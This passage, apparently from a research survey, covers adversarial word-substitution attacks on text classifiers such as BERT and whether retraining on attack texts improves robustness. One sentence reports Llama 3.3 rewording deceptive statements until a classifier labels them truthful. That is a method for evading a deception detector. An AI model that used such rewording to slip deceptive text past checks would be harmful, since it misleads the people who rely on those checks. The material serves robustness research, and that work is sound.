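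The success rate can also underestimate how often rewording changes a model's output, because word replacement doesn't test changes to sentence structure or style. Llama 3.3 rewrote most deceptive statements so that a classifier labeled them truthful, and on average it needed only 2.4 attempts to reach its largest effect on the classifier. A fair test of ordinary rewording would use many natural paraphrases that people have checked, including ones nobody chose for their effect on the model.

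### Training on attack texts

Researchers also use attacks to produce extra training data, but disagree about whether training on this data makes models harder to fool. Jin and colleagues added texts from successful TextFooler attacks to BERT's training data, keeping the original labels. The retrained model's accuracy under TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The attack also had to change more words.

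Morris and colleagues found no significant improvement in robustness on MR. They added either 7,382 texts from TextFooler or 825 from TFAdjusted to the training data, and trained five models on each set. Robustness varied a lot between models trained on the same data. They therefore suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each set and happened to get a better result with the added texts. Accuracy on normal reviews fell slightly with the TextFooler texts and rose slightly with the TFAdjusted ones.

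Results on AG News are more encouraging. Training BERT on CLARE's texts cut CLARE's success rate from 79.1% to 61.1% and lowered accuracy on normal articles by only 0.2 percentage points. Hauser and colleagues also found a large improvement there after adding about 103,000 TextFooler texts.

The amount of training data could explain the difference, since AG News has 120,000 articles and MR has fewer than 10,000 reviews. But CLARE's success rate also fell by 12.3 points when BERT trained on only a tenth of the AG News articles and their edited versions. Repeating the AG News experiments with several models, as Morris and colleagues did on MR, would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

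The quality of the texts may also matter when they are used for training, even though no person needs to read them. Researchers normally keep the original label when they add attack texts to the training data, so BAE's "bad acting" review would be labeled positive, which would teach the model the wrong answer. Ungrammatical text that keeps its meaning doesn't have this problem, and could help a model cope with badly written input.
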